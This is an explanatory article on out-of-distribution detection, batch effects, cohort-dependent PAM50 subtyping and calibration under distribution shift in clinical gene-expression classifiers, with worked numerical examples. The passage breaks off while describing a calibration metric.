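# Out-of-distribution detection and robustness to distribution shift in medical gene-expression models

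## What a gene-expression model assumes about new samples

A cell copies its active genes into RNA, and the amount of RNA from a gene shows roughly how active that gene is. A gene-expression profile is a list of numbers giving the measured activity of many genes in one sample of tissue or blood. Medical gene-expression models use this profile to predict something a doctor needs to know, such as where a tumour began or which drug will work. Developers train these models on samples from particular patients and hospitals, measured on particular machines, and clinics then use them on samples from other people.

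A sample is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. OOD detection aims to flag such samples before anyone acts on the model's predictions, while work on robustness aims to keep the predictions correct despite the shift. Both have to start from the model's assumptions about new samples, some of which are introduced long before the classifier runs.

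### From biopsy to prediction

The Tempus Tumor Origin test is a commercial classifier for tumours whose site of origin doctors cannot establish. The hospital has usually preserved the biopsy in formalin and paraffin, which breaks the RNA into fragments. A pathologist checks that tumour cells make up at least 20% of the tissue. The laboratory then extracts the RNA, measures its quantity and fragment length, and continues only if there are at least 50 nanograms.

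The next step is to measure how active each gene is. A microarray is a surface carrying short pieces of DNA, each matching a known gene. Labelled material from the sample sticks to these pieces, and its brightness indicates how active each gene was. RNA sequencing converts the RNA to DNA, reads millions of fragments and counts how many match each gene. *Designing RNA sequencing experiments* says that sequencing is more sensitive and can detect transcripts that nobody had listed in advance. Older methods are still in medical use. According to *Advances in Breast Cancer Diagnostics*, the breast-cancer test MammaPrint measures 70 genes on a microarray, while a competing test, Oncotype DX, measures 21 genes by RT-PCR, which copies chosen RNAs until a machine can quantify them. Brightness and counts are different quantities, so the same RNA sample gives different numbers on different platforms.

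Raw counts also depend on how many fragments the machine happened to read. Normalisation corrects for this and for other technical factors such as gene length. Software then commonly puts every gene on the same scale,

z = (x − m) / s,

where x is the gene's normalised activity and m and s are its mean and standard deviation in the training samples. The Tumor Origin test fixes all such values on its training set and applies them unchanged to each new patient. This is the first place where the new sample has to resemble the old ones. If another laboratory's procedure raises the reading for a gene, z goes up although the tumour is the same.

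The test then keeps 5,498 of 20,061 genes, dropping those that barely varied among the training tumours and those that its developers could not measure reproducibly. This selection is sensible for telling known tumours apart, but a gene that barely varied in training may mark a tumour type absent from training, and the classifier can no longer use it.

The classifier itself computes a raw score, or logit, for each of K possible classes (here 68 cancer subtypes). The softmax function turns the logits a₁, …, a_K into probabilities:

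p_k = exp(a_k) / [exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_K)].

The report to the doctor gives the class with the highest probability. Calibration is the separate question of whether predictions made with 90% probability are correct nine times in ten.

All of this concerns bulk data, in which one profile averages over every cell in the sample. Single-cell sequencing tags the RNA of each cell with its own barcode and yields a profile per cell. It shows rare cell types that bulk data hides, but a single cell holds so little RNA that the laboratory must amplify it more than a million-fold, and an active gene can be recorded as zero. *Integration of Bulk and Single-Cell RNA Sequencing Analyses in Biomedicine* (Golushko and Buzdin, 2026) attributes the clinical dominance of bulk sequencing to cost and to the fact that single-cell methods mostly require fresh or frozen tissue. Averaging also complicates prediction,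 since a bulk tumour profile can change because the cancer cells behave differently or because the biopsy caught more immune cells, and we can't tell which from the profile alone.

### What the models are for

The Tumor Origin test, trained on 43,726 tumours, named the right subtype for 91% of the samples that its developers had held out.

The US Food and Drug Administration cleared TriVerity, a blood test for infection and sepsis, in January 2025. It measures 29 RNAs and returns scores for bacterial infection, viral infection and the need for intensive care in about half an hour. *Clinical validation of an AI-based blood testing device for diagnosis and prognosis* (Liesenfeld, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports valid results from 1,222 emergency patients.

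Prosigna is a prognostic test of tumour tissue that the OPTIMA trial used to decide who needed chemotherapy after breast-cancer surgery. Of the 4,429 participants, 68% had a low score, according to the University of Glasgow's *Gene test can safely spare many breast cancer patients of chemotherapy* (2026). After five years, 93.6% of the low-score patients who had received hormone therapy alone were alive without recurrence, compared with 94.8% of those who had also received chemotherapy. All participants were 40 or older, and the researchers say they do not yet know whether the result holds for younger patients.

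Drug response is harder to predict. In *Deep molecular profiling of synovial biopsies in the STRAP trial*, Lewis, Çubuk and colleagues (2025) sequenced RNA from joint tissue taken before treatment from 208 people with rheumatoid arthritis. They trained a separate model for each of three drugs, using data from 67 to 72 patients per model.

### One distribution for old and new patients

The standard assumption in machine learning is that training and new samples are drawn independently from one joint distribution P(x, y), where x is a gene-expression profile and y is its label, such as a diagnosis or drug response (Shi, Xu and Hu, 2025, *Out of distribution learning in bioinformatics*). Two biopsies from the same patient are not independent, so the developers of the Tumor Origin test kept all of a patient's samples together in either the training or the validation data. Ensuring that training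 and new samples come from the same distribution is harder.

Training looks for a function f that makes the average loss over n training patients small,

(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

where L measures how far a prediction lies from the truth. What everybody wants is a small expected loss over future patients. The average can stand in for that expectation only if future patients come from the same population, a condition that Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, call crucial. They add that more data from the same biased source will not repair the mismatch.

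Distribution shift means that the joint distribution when the model is used, P′(x, y), differs from the training distribution, P(x, y). Since P(x, y) equals both P(x) P(y | x) and P(y) P(x | y), it helps to identify which factor has changed.

In covariate shift the profiles change while the relation of label to profile stays put:

P′(x) ≠ P(x), P′(y | x) = P(y | x).

Suppose a study of lung-cancer subtypes discards every profile with a weak tumour signal, and a clinic later submits such profiles as well. The study selected on the profile x alone, so the relation between profile and subtype is unchanged, but the model had few or no training examples like the clinic's weak-signal samples. Dockès and colleagues show that a flexible model can still perform well under such a covariate shift if it has captured the relation properly. A linear model fitted to only part of the range can make large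 errors elsewhere.

In label shift the classes change in frequency, while the profiles within each class stay as they were:

P′(y) ≠ P(y), P′(x | y) = P(x | y).

In the TriVerity data, 63.1% of patients whose diagnosis the reviewing doctors agreed on had a bacterial infection, and these patients received a "Very High" bacterial score 8.04 times as often as the others. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the test by this ratio, so a "Very High" score gives odds of 1.71 × 8.04 ≈ 13.7, or a 93% probability of bacterial infection. If the test were used in a clinic where 20% of patients have bacterial infections and nothing else changed, the odds would be 0.25 × 8.04 ≈ 2.0, and the probability would be 67%. Anyone who knows the new frequency can easily make this correction.

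In concept shift the relation itself changes. In its pure form,

P′(x) = P(x), P′(y | x) ≠ P(y | x).

The arthritis trial comes close to this. It assigned the drugs at random, so the profiles before treatment had the same distribution in every group, apart from chance. Lewis and colleagues found that high activity of B-cell genes such as *MS4A1* and *PAX5* was associated with response to rituximab, which removes B cells, and with non-response to tocilizumab, which blocks an inflammatory signal. A model trained to predict response in the rituximab group would therefore use high activity of those genes to predict response in the tocilizumab group, where it was associated with non-response.

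A method that examines only the expression profiles cannot detect a pure concept shift, because the distribution of profiles has not changed. Label shift is nearly as hard to detect, because each profile looks ordinary and the change appears only in the mix of profiles across many patients. In practice, these shifts seldom occur alone. A new hospital may bring older patients, rarer diseases and a batch effect (a systematic difference caused by how people handled or measured the samples) at the same time.

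### Flagging a single sample

An OOD detector gives each profile x a score S(x), with higher scores for more unusual samples, and flags x when S(x) exceeds a threshold τ. Lowering τ catches more OOD samples but raises more false alarms. A very simple score is one minus the classifier's highest probability. The Tumor Origin test in effect uses this score with τ = 0.65, since the laboratory reports a result as indeterminate when no subtype reaches 35%. This would have happened for 1% of the validation samples.

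The definition leaves open what the detector should find, and people want at least three different things from it.

- An unknown class: a tumour type that was not among the K classes in training. No answer the classifier can give is right, and the case needs a pathologist.
- A known class measured differently: an ordinary colon tumour, say, from a laboratory with another platform. A right answer exists, and the model may or may not still reach it.
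- An unusable sample: RNA too degraded, or too little tumour in the tissue. Here the remedy is a new sample, if the patient can give one.

The colon tumour is OOD by the definition that opened this section, but researchers disagree about such cases. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, counts known classes with a changed appearance as in-distribution, because the classifier ought to handle them, and reserves detection for new classes. A clinic needs to know whether the prediction still holds after the change, which an OOD score does not directly measure. There is a good case for evaluating detection and prediction separately. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* argues for separate evaluation in models of how cells react to drugs and other interventions, because a single combined score can make success on an easy kind of shift look like success in general.

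Some kinds of out-of-distribution sample can be much harder to detect than others. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar list for medical images: unrelated inputs, badly prepared inputs and unseen diseases. On chest X-rays, many of the detectors tested handled the first two, but none was reliably better than guessing on unseen diseases.

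The classifier's own output is also most misleading for samples from unknown classes. Softmax probabilities are positive and sum to one over the K classes, so some class always ranks first. For example, three classes with logits 4, 1 and 0 have probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 (rounded). Subtracting 50 from every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it cannot represent "none of these". The classifier's confidence can also rise as a sample moves further from the training data. In a linear model without intercepts, doubling every number in the profile doubles the logits to 8, 2 and 0, which raises the top probability to 0.997.

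Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trace confident errors on unfamiliar inputs to how classifiers are trained. A classifier of cats and dogs learns the features that separate cats from dogs, and if an airplane happens to share some of them, the classifier may label it as one or the other with full confidence. Likewise, a model trained to tell lung from colon tumours can label a rare sarcoma as lung with 99% confidence if the sarcoma happens to share the gene activity that separates the two. The problem also affects clinical classifiers, at least those that use a related kind of data. Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, warn that tumour classifiers built on DNA methylation (chemical marks on DNA) can give faulty predictions for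 tumour types missing from their reference cohorts.

### Measuring a detector: AUROC

Most studies evaluate a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As the detection threshold loosens, the curve plots the share of OOD samples caught against the share of in-distribution samples wrongly flagged. The area under it is the chance that a random OOD sample scores higher than a random in-distribution one.

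Suppose three in-distribution samples score 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, and two OOD samples score 0.5 and 0.9. AUROC is the fraction of the six possible pairs in which the OOD sample scores higher than the in-distribution one, with ties counting half. The OOD sample at 0.9 scores higher than all three in-distribution samples, and the one at 0.5 scores higher than two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. Catching both OOD samples requires a threshold below 0.5, which also flags the in-distribution sample at 0.6, a false alarm for one in three ordinary patients. AUROC doesn't show this trade-off because it covers all thresholds at once.

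Diagnostic tests are also scored by AUROC, with sick and healthy patients in place of OOD and in-distribution samples, and the result depends on which patients are compared. TriVerity's bacterial score reached an AUROC of 0.83 among the 729 patients with an agreed diagnosis, but this fell to 0.76 when Liesenfeld and colleagues included the doubtful cases. A detector's AUROC depends just as much on the choice of OOD samples. In *Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines*, detection AUROC rose with the severity of the shift, so a high value may only mean that the test samples were very different from the training data.

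### Many genes, few patients

Much of the research on OOD detection has used images. ImageNet, a standard training collection, has over a million labelled pictures, whereas a gene-expression study may measure thousands of genes in only a few hundred patients. The Tumor Origin test, with tens of thousands of tumours, is an exception.

One consequence is that irrelevant genes hide the signal from relevant ones. If 5,000 genes vary independently, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, an ordinary sample's squared distance from the training average is about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 100. An unknown tumour type that departs from the average by three standard deviations in 20 of those genes adds only 180 to the squared distance, so the unknown tumours overlap heavily with ordinary samples. The extra 180 would be unmistakable if the distance were measured on those 20 genes alone, where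 an ordinary sample's value is about 20 with a standard deviation of about 6, but nobody knows beforehand which genes to use.

Image models have the same problem. Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in the features of several image networks, which raised the AUROC of a standard distance score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the OOD images to pick those directions, and directions that worked well for one OOD collection made detection worse on others.

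In real data, the expression levels of genes rise and fall together, which in principle lets a detector discount normal variation. To do this, it must estimate how the genes vary together, and 5,000 genes form about 12.5 million pairs. Two hundred patients are too few to estimate these relationships reliably, because their profiles vary in at most 199 directions around the average. The training data show no variation in any other direction, so the developer has to assume how much is normal there.

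Image researchers can also make extra training data by shifting or cropping a picture without changing its label, but a gene-expression profile has no obvious edit that is equally harmless. Small cohorts leave few samples for setting the threshold τ. If a hospital can set aside 100 in-distribution samples and wants a false-alarm rate of 5%, the five highest scores determine τ.

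## How new expression profiles come to differ from the training data

A new profile can differ from the training data because the lab measured the sample differently or because the tissue itself is different. A technical difference doesn't change the correct diagnosis, so it would be best to remove it. A biological difference may be what the doctor needs to know, so removing it can do harm. The two kinds of difference often look alike in the expression values.

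### Technical causes

On a logarithmic scale, a simple model of the measurement is

y = a + b·x + noise,

where x is a gene's true activity, y is the recorded value, and a and b depend on the gene, platform, laboratory and batch. If a were the same for every gene, subtracting each sample's average would remove it. But batch effects differ from gene to gene, so this kind of normalisation usually leaves them in place, as Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014), in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, point out. They cite earlier work that linked between 32.1% and 99.5% of the measured variables to batch, depending on the data set.

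A change of platform alters both a and b. A microarray has a minimum brightness, because some material always sticks to the wrong DNA, and a maximum, because the strongest spots saturate. Differences between samples shrink near both limits, so b falls. The new platform may also not measure some of the genes. Patil, Bachant-Winner and colleagues (2014), in *Avoiding test set bias with rank-based prediction*, collected 28 breast-cancer data sets from 15 platforms. Together the platforms covered 29,124 genes, but they had only 1,531 in common, mainly because some laboratories had used small custom arrays.

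The software that turns sequencing reads into gene values can also cause a shift. *Machine learning for RNA sequencing-based intrinsic subtyping of breast cancer* (Cascianelli, Molineris and colleagues, 2020) compared two common methods, RSEM and FPKM, using PAM50, a 50-gene classifier of breast-cancer subtypes that compares each tumour with a reference profile. More than 96% of the subtype calls matched the published ones when the reference and the tumours had been processed the same way, but only 80–87% matched when the processing differed.

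Library preparation is the laboratory work that turns RNA into DNA fragments ready for sequencing. Most RNA in a cell is ribosomal and reveals little about disease, so laboratories either remove it or select the RNAs that end in a tail of adenines. The second method misses RNAs without a tail, including those of most histone genes, and captures only the piece of a broken RNA that still has the tail attached. Removing an abundant RNA also changes the measured level of every other gene, because sequencing measures shares of a total. For example, if depletion reduces haemoglobin RNA from 70% to 10% of the fragments from a blood sample, the share left for all other genes rises from 30% to 90%. Each of those genes then appears three times as active, although the patient's white blood cells are the same.

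Sequencing depth, the number of fragments that the machine reads, mostly affects the noise. If one fragment in a million comes from a given gene, reading 50 million fragments gives about 50 counts, with a standard deviation from chance alone of about 7, or 14% of the mean. Reading 5 million gives about 5 counts, with a standard deviation of 2.2, or 45%. At one million, the expected count is 1 and the machine records zero 37% of the time. Dividing each count by the sample's total puts the averages on the same scale but leaves the extra noise, so a shallow sample can look unusual in thousands of weakly active genes at once.

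Hospitals can also handle samples differently while following the same protocol. Liefaard, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection*, tried to detect breast cancer from the RNA in blood platelets, using samples from 266 women with cancer and 212 without. Six hospitals collected the blood under one published protocol, and a single laboratory did all the sequencing. On average, the hospital still accounted for 19% of the variance in gene expression, against 14% for cancer. Genes involved in platelet activation differed strongly between the hospitals. The protocol allowed up to 48 hours between drawing the blood and isolating the platelets, and one hospital usually took 2–6 hours while another took 12–24. The difference in delay is a plausible cause because platelets become more active as they wait, but nobody could test this because some hospitals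 had not recorded their times.

Even within one hospital, expression profiles can shift over time. A classifier that Liefaard and colleagues trained on one hospital's samples had an AUROC of only 0.62 on samples that the same hospital collected later.

### Biological causes

Most biopsies contain normal cells as well as tumour cells. If a fraction p of the RNA comes from the tumour cells, the bulk reading for a gene, before taking logarithms, is roughly

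x = p·t + (1 − p)·n,

where t and n are the readings that pure tumour and pure normal tissue would give. With t = 100 and n = 10, the reading is 82 when p is 0.8 and 28 when p is 0.2. The gene appears to have lost two thirds of its activity, while the cancer cells are unchanged. *Systematic Bias in Genomic Classification Due to Contaminating Non-neoplastic Tissue* examines this in 55 pairs of tumour and normal tissue. As the share of normal tissue rose, PAM50 moved tumours from more aggressive subtypes to less aggressive ones, which would lead doctors to underestimate the risk. The genes behind MammaPrint and Oncotype DX gave errors in no predictable direction.

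An expression profile also depends on which part of a lesion is sampled. *The breast pre-cancer atlas illustrates the molecular and micro-environmental diversity* describes lesions that have not yet invaded the surrounding breast. In ten cases the researchers sampled two regions with the same grade and microscopic appearance, and in five of the ten, PAM50 assigned the two regions different subtypes. Disagreement was more common when the regions were further apart. PAM50's developers built it for invasive cancer, so these lesions already differed from the tumors it was meant to classify.

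A biopsy of breast cancer that has spread to the liver usually includes some liver cells, which make so much albumin RNA that even a few of them visibly change the profile. The cancer cells may have changed as well. *Mapping molecular subtype specific alterations in breast cancer brain metastases* traces tumours that switched PAM50 subtype between the breast and the brain. Differences in how samples were stored can easily be mistaken for differences between tumour sites. In *Genomic and immune profiling of breast cancer brain metastases*, 31 of the 65 brain samples were frozen, whereas all 13 samples from elsewhere in the body were formalin-fixed and paraffin-embedded. The researchers expected storage to affect expression, so they determined subtypes separately for each storage method.

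Treatment can change a profile within days. Steroids raise the number of one type of white blood cell in the blood (neutrophils) and lower the number of another (lymphocytes), which shifts thousands of readings in a bulk blood profile. Hormone therapy for breast cancer reduces the activity of genes that oestrogen switches on. If a model was trained on untreated patients, as the arthritis models of Lewis and colleagues were, profiles taken after treatment begins therefore come from a different distribution. Liefaard and colleagues suspected such an effect in their platelet data, because most chemotherapy suppresses the bone marrow that produces platelets, but they lacked treatment records for most of the women.

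Age alters the mix of immune cells in blood. For example, older patients have fewer naive T cells, which have not yet responded to an infection. The size of the effect depends on the tissue. Liefaard and colleagues cite a study of healthy people that found only minor differences in platelets by age and sex.

Ancestry can affect expression profiles because genetic variants that raise or lower a gene's activity are more common in some populations than in others. This effect is hard to measure because cohorts from different populations usually also come from different laboratories. *Prediction consistency and clinical presentations of breast cancer molecular subtypes* applied three sets of subtyping genes to Han Chinese patients. Two of the sets left more tumours unclassified until the researchers adjusted for differences between microarray studies, which suggests that much of the apparent population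 difference was technical.

A disease absent from training is the extreme case of label shift. The correction for a new frequency that works for TriVerity multiplies the model's odds, so it cannot work for a disease to which the model assigns no odds.

### When the batch becomes a shortcut

Cases and controls often come from different places, because cancer hospitals have plenty of patients and few healthy visitors. Two of the six hospitals in the platelet study contributed these samples:

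| | Breast cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts General Hospital, Boston | 94 | 0 |
| VU University Medical Center, Amsterdam | 6 | 149 |

A model that predicted "cancer" for every sample from Boston and "no cancer" for every sample from Amsterdam, based only on the hospital, would be right for 243 of the 249 women (98%), because the batch is confounded with the diagnosis. Training only lowers the average loss, so a gene that differs between the hospitals is as useful for prediction as one that differs because of cancer, and possibly more useful if the batch effect is stronger.

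In the full study, the main classifier reached an AUROC of 0.85 on held-out women from the same six hospitals. It reached only 0.55, close to guessing, on 73 new women from a single hospital, where knowing the hospital could not help. The new patients also had fewer advanced cancers, with 5% at stage IV compared with 24% of the held-out patients. This difference can explain only a small part of the drop, because the classifier reached 0.81 on held-out cancers at stages I and II. Confounding does not fully explain the drop either. The classifier from a single hospital also performed poorly on that hospital's later samples, so the cancer signal in platelets may simply be weak.

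Soneson and colleagues used a simulation to help isolate the effect of confounding. They divided real expression profiles into two groups with no true difference and added an artificial batch effect to the training data. They then estimated each classifier's error by cross-validation, which holds out parts of the same data set in turn, and compared it with the error on independent data. Because the groups did not truly differ, the error on independent data was always about 50%. Cross-validation gave nearly the same error when both batches had the same mix of groups, but gave an error of zero when each group had its own batch.

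The researchers also simulated data in which some genes truly differed between the groups. Mild confounding then did not noticeably bias the estimated error, although the gene-selection method mattered. A test that ranked genes one at a time selected many batch-related genes, whereas the lasso, which weighs all the genes together, mostly selected genes that truly differed. Batch correction can also help at this level of confounding, but if the batches coincide exactly with the groups, the data cannot show which differences come from the batches and which from the groups.

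OOD detection offers little protection against a shortcut, such as a learned association between Boston samples and cancer. A blood sample from a healthy woman in Boston would resemble the many Boston samples in the training data, so a detector would be unlikely to flag it, and the classifier could label it as cancer with high confidence.

### Subtype calls that depend on the other patients

Normalisation can create a shift. PAM50 assigns a breast tumour to one of five subtypes: luminal A, luminal B, HER2-enriched, basal-like or normal-like. Luminal tumours usually have the oestrogen receptor (ER-positive), and basal-like ones usually lack it (ER-negative). Each subtype has an average profile, or centroid, over the 50 genes. Researchers usually centre the data by subtracting each gene's mean or median in the cohort, then choose the centroid whose ranking of the genes correlates best with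 the tumour's.

Centring is meant to remove the technical shift a. Leek (2015), in *A surprisingly tricky issue when using genomic signatures for personalized medicine*, warns that researchers commonly normalise across all the patients they are testing. Each patient's prediction then depends on who the other patients are. To see why, let a share π of the cohort be ER-positive, and let a gene's mean activity be μ₊ in those tumours and μ₋ in the others. Taking b = 1, the cohort mean is

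a + π·μ₊ + (1 − π)·μ₋.

Subtracting the cohort mean removes a, but makes each tumour's centred value depend on π. In a cohort with a different share π′, every centred value shifts by (π − π′)(μ₊ − μ₋).

Suppose a tumour has expression 8 for a gene whose mean is μ₊ = 8.5 in ER-positive tumours and μ₋ = 3.5 in ER-negative tumours, and let a = 0. In a cohort that is half ER-positive, the gene's mean is 6, so the tumour scores +2 after the mean is subtracted. In a cohort of only luminal tumours, all ER-positive, the mean is 8.5 and the same tumour scores −0.5. Changes like this across several genes can flip the tumour's assigned subtype.

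| | Gene A | Gene B | Gene C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Mean of mixed cohort | 6 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Tumour centred on mixed cohort | +2 | +1 | −1.5 |
| Mean of luminal cohort | 8.5 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| Tumour centred on luminal cohort | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

If the luminal centroid ranks the genes A, B, C from highest to lowest and the basal-like centroid ranks them C, B, A, the tumour's rank correlation with the luminal centroid is +1 in the mixed cohort and −1 in the luminal cohort. The call therefore changes from luminal to basal-like, even though the tumour and its measurement are the same.

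The usual correction for label shift, which adjusts for the new subtype frequencies, is not enough after centring because centring also shifts the profiles within each subtype.

In real cohorts, centring one subgroup of tumours separately can change many of their subtype calls. Zhao, Rødland and colleagues (2015), in *Molecular subtyping for clinically defined breast cancer subgroups*, did this with the 64 ER-negative tumours from PAM50's own training cohort, and PAM50 changed the subtype of 26 of them (41%). Doing the same with the 54 ER-positive tumours changed 15 (28%). Zhao and colleagues also centred 77 triple-negative tumours, which lack the oestrogen and progesterone receptors and HER2, without the rest of their cohort. This changed 41 of the 77 published calls, and the share called basal-like fell from 84% to 36%.

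Less extreme cohorts have the problem too. Patil and colleagues drew groups of 40 patients from a cohort of 198 and varied the share of ER-negative tumours. Agreement with the original calls was close to its highest when the share matched the full cohort's 32%, and fell when the share was higher or lower. *BreastSubtypeR* (Yang, Hartman and Sifakis, 2025) presents software that checks a cohort before choosing a subtyping method. The software treats a cohort as too different from PAM50's training data if at most 39% or at least 69% of its tumours are ER-positive. In simulated cohorts with 10% ER-positive tumours, the methods it rejected were right 71% of the time on average, compared with 90% for those it kept.

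Even when the ER ratio is matched, some subtype calls depend on which reference samples are chosen. Cascianelli and colleagues built ten references, each from 400 randomly chosen tumours with the same ER ratio, and any two of them agreed on about 95% of calls. Agreement with published calls, which used a different ratio, was 85.5%. In *Breast cancer clustering integrating complete gene expression profiles and genetic ancestry*, 24 of 204 samples (12%) changed subtype depending on whether the researchers pooled and batch-corrected 12 projects or classified each project separately. *Molecular profiling of aromatase inhibitor sensitive and resistant ER+HER2- postmenopausal breast cancers* describes a search through 1.5 million random reference sets for the one that best reproduced another test's calls. The best set used eight samples and matched 57 of 59 calls, but this 97% agreement is probably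 optimistic because the set was selected using the same 59 calls.

Some of these changes occur in tumours that were already borderline. In *Effect of cross-platform gene-expression, computational methods on breast cancer subtyping* (Cheang, Rimawi and colleagues, 2024), the two best-matching subtypes had correlations within 0.1 of each other in 50 of 222 patients. A small shift is enough to reverse the order of two subtypes that close, and the new call may be no worse than the first. Borderline tumours can't explain the triple-negative result, where many calls moved from basal-like to luminal, at the other end of the range.

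Zhao and colleagues got their highest error rates when they left out the centring, because the technical shift then stayed in the data. They got better results by subtracting a percentile suited to the cohort's ER status, which reduced the changed calls among the triple-negative tumours from 41 to 5. Their method still needs a whole cohort, but a clinic often has to classify a single patient. Prosigna, the commercial version of PAM50, avoids cohort centring by measuring a standard reference sample supplied with the kit, so these error rates apply to research use of PAM50 and not to Prosigna.

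### Cell lines and patients' tumours

The gap is larger for models that predict drug response. Nobody can give a patient hundreds of drugs to see which work, so researchers usually train on cell lines, which are cancer cells that keep dividing in the laboratory. In *Trust me if you can*, Lenhof, Eckhart and colleagues (2024) note that cell lines reflect tumour biology only to some extent, and that about 1,000 are available for training, with tens of thousands of measurements for each.

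One reason is that a cell line contains only cancer cells (p = 1 in the mixture formula), whereas a patient's biopsy also contains immune cells, blood vessels and connective tissue. A gene that only immune cells use might have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 across cell lines from solid tumours. A patient's tumour with a reading of 4 would then get z = (4 − 0.1)/0.1 = 39, far beyond anything in training. Dropping genes that barely vary, as the Tumor Origin test does, removes the extreme value but also removes information about the patient's immune cells.

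Cancer cells grown in a dish also differ from those in patients. Only some tumours grow in a dish, and those that do tend to be fast-growing and aggressive. The cells live on plastic in a nutrient-rich liquid, without hormones and signals from neighbouring tissue. Over many generations the fastest-dividing cells take over, so genes for cell division are more active than in most patients' tumours. Some researchers grow human tumours in mice instead, which restores a three-dimensional tissue, but mouse cells replace the human connective tissue, and the mice must lack a working immune system to accept the graft.

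The labels also change between cell lines and patients. In a cell-line experiment, the label is usually a measure of how strongly the drug inhibits the cells, such as the concentration needed to halve their growth. For a patient, it may be whether the tumour shrinks over several months, which also depends on how much of the drug reaches the tumour, how quickly the liver breaks it down and whether the immune system attacks the cancer. A drug that works by releasing immune cells to attack the cancer can cure a patient but have no effect on cancer cells grown in a dish. This change in how profiles relate to labels is called concept shift, and making the two sets of profiles look alike will not remove it.

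Of the 36 drug-response methods that Lenhof and colleagues reviewed, only two estimated how reliable each prediction was, and none checked for out-of-distribution samples.

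## Why accuracy on held-out data hides failures

Suppose a classifier names the right tumour type for 97% of held-out samples, which come from the same collection as the training data but played no part in training. In a clinic, 5% of tumours belong to types that were absent from training, and the classifier gets all of these wrong. It is right for only 80% of the rest, because another laboratory measured them. Its accuracy in use is

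0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76.

Of the 21 percentage points of accuracy lost, the unseen types account for about 5 and the shift in the known types for about 16. Nobody could have predicted the loss from the held-out accuracy, which would have been 97% whatever the clinic's patients were like. A larger held-out set would not help. Increasing it tenfold from 1,434 samples would reduce the margin of error from about ±0.9 points to about ±0.3, but the result would still not measure accuracy on the clinic's patients.

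### Confidence when accuracy falls

A fall in accuracy does less harm if the model's confidence falls too, because the laboratory can then hold back the doubtful predictions. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how well confidence and accuracy agree. To compute it, sort n predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the highest class probability. In each bin B_m, compare the share of correct predictions, acc(B_m), with the average confidence, conf(B_m), and weight the gap by the size of the bin:

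ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

Suppose 80 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95, and 68 of them are correct (0.85). The other 20 have an average confidence of 0.60, and 11 are correct (0.55). The expected calibration error (ECE) is then 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09. A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. For example, a classifier that always predicted the most common tumour type, with a confidence equal to that type's frequency, would have an ECE of zero.

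MacDonald, Foley and colleagues (2022), in *Generalising uncertainty improves accuracy and safety of deep learning analytics*, measured how a real shift affects calibration. They trained neural networks to identify the tissue where a cancer began, using RNA sequencing of 8,202 primary tumours of 32 types from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection. They held out another 1,434 tumours from the same collection. The shifted test data were 392 metastatic tumours from TCGA, 479 from a separate collection of metastases called Met500, and 461 primary and metastatic tumours from the researchers' own data. Some of the shifted samples belonged to types absent from training.

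The study compared four models built on the same architecture:

- a plain network, which gives one set of probabilities per sample;
- a dropout network, which processes each sample many times with a random subset of its neurons switched off and averages the results;
- a constrained network, which adds to dropout a limit on how far the network can shrink or stretch the differences between samples, so that an unusual profile stays unusual inside it;
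- an ensemble of eight constrained networks with different starting values.

The models had about equal held-out accuracy by design, ranging from 96.79% for the ensemble to 97.07% for the plain network, a difference of four samples. On shifted samples of known types, accuracy fell to 80.30% for the plain network and 82.04% for the ensemble. This 1.74-point gap is small enough that it could partly be chance.

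The difference in calibration was much larger. All four models were well calibrated on held-out data, but on the shifted samples the ECE was 16% for the plain network and 5% for both the constrained network and the ensemble. A developer choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the plain network, but on the shifted samples its confidence was above its accuracy in every bin. Its average confidence on those samples must therefore have been about 96% (its 80% accuracy plus the 16% ECE), which is close to its accuracy on held-out data.

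Developers often correct a model's calibration by rescaling the logits until confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. MacDonald and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this repairs overconfidence on in-distribution data but not on shifted data. The plain network was already well calibrated on the held-out data used to fit the rescaling, so there was little to correct.

### Measuring the loss after rejecting doubtful cases

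A laboratory can choose an uncertainty threshold and report only the predictions below it. The study measured uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, which is zero when the model gives one type all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more types. To evaluate the models for this use, the researchers first tried an existing measure, the area under the F1-retention curve. (The version of F1 they used is equal to accuracy.)

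The curve starts with the model's accuracy on all samples. The evaluator then replaces the most uncertain prediction with the true answer, recomputes the accuracy, and repeats until no predictions remain. If the uncertain predictions are mostly wrong, the curve rises quickly and the area under it is large. On the shifted data, including unseen types, the areas ranged only from 93.25% for the dropout network to 93.67% for the constrained one.

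The models scored so similarly because the curve depends only on which predictions are correct and on the order of the uncertainties. Two models that make the same errors and rank patients in the same order of uncertainty have the same curve, even if one reports confidences between 95% and 99% and the other between 50% and 90%. A laboratory that accepts only predictions above 90% confidence would accept every prediction from the first model and none from the second.

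MacDonald and colleagues therefore devised the area between the development and production curves (ADP), which starts from a threshold set on held-out data:

1. Discard the most uncertain held-out predictions one at a time, recording the accuracy of those that remain.
2. Choose a target accuracy t, such as 98.5%, and find the uncertainty threshold u(t) at which the remaining predictions reach it.
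3. Apply the same threshold to the shifted data and compute the accuracy A(u(t)) of the predictions it accepts.
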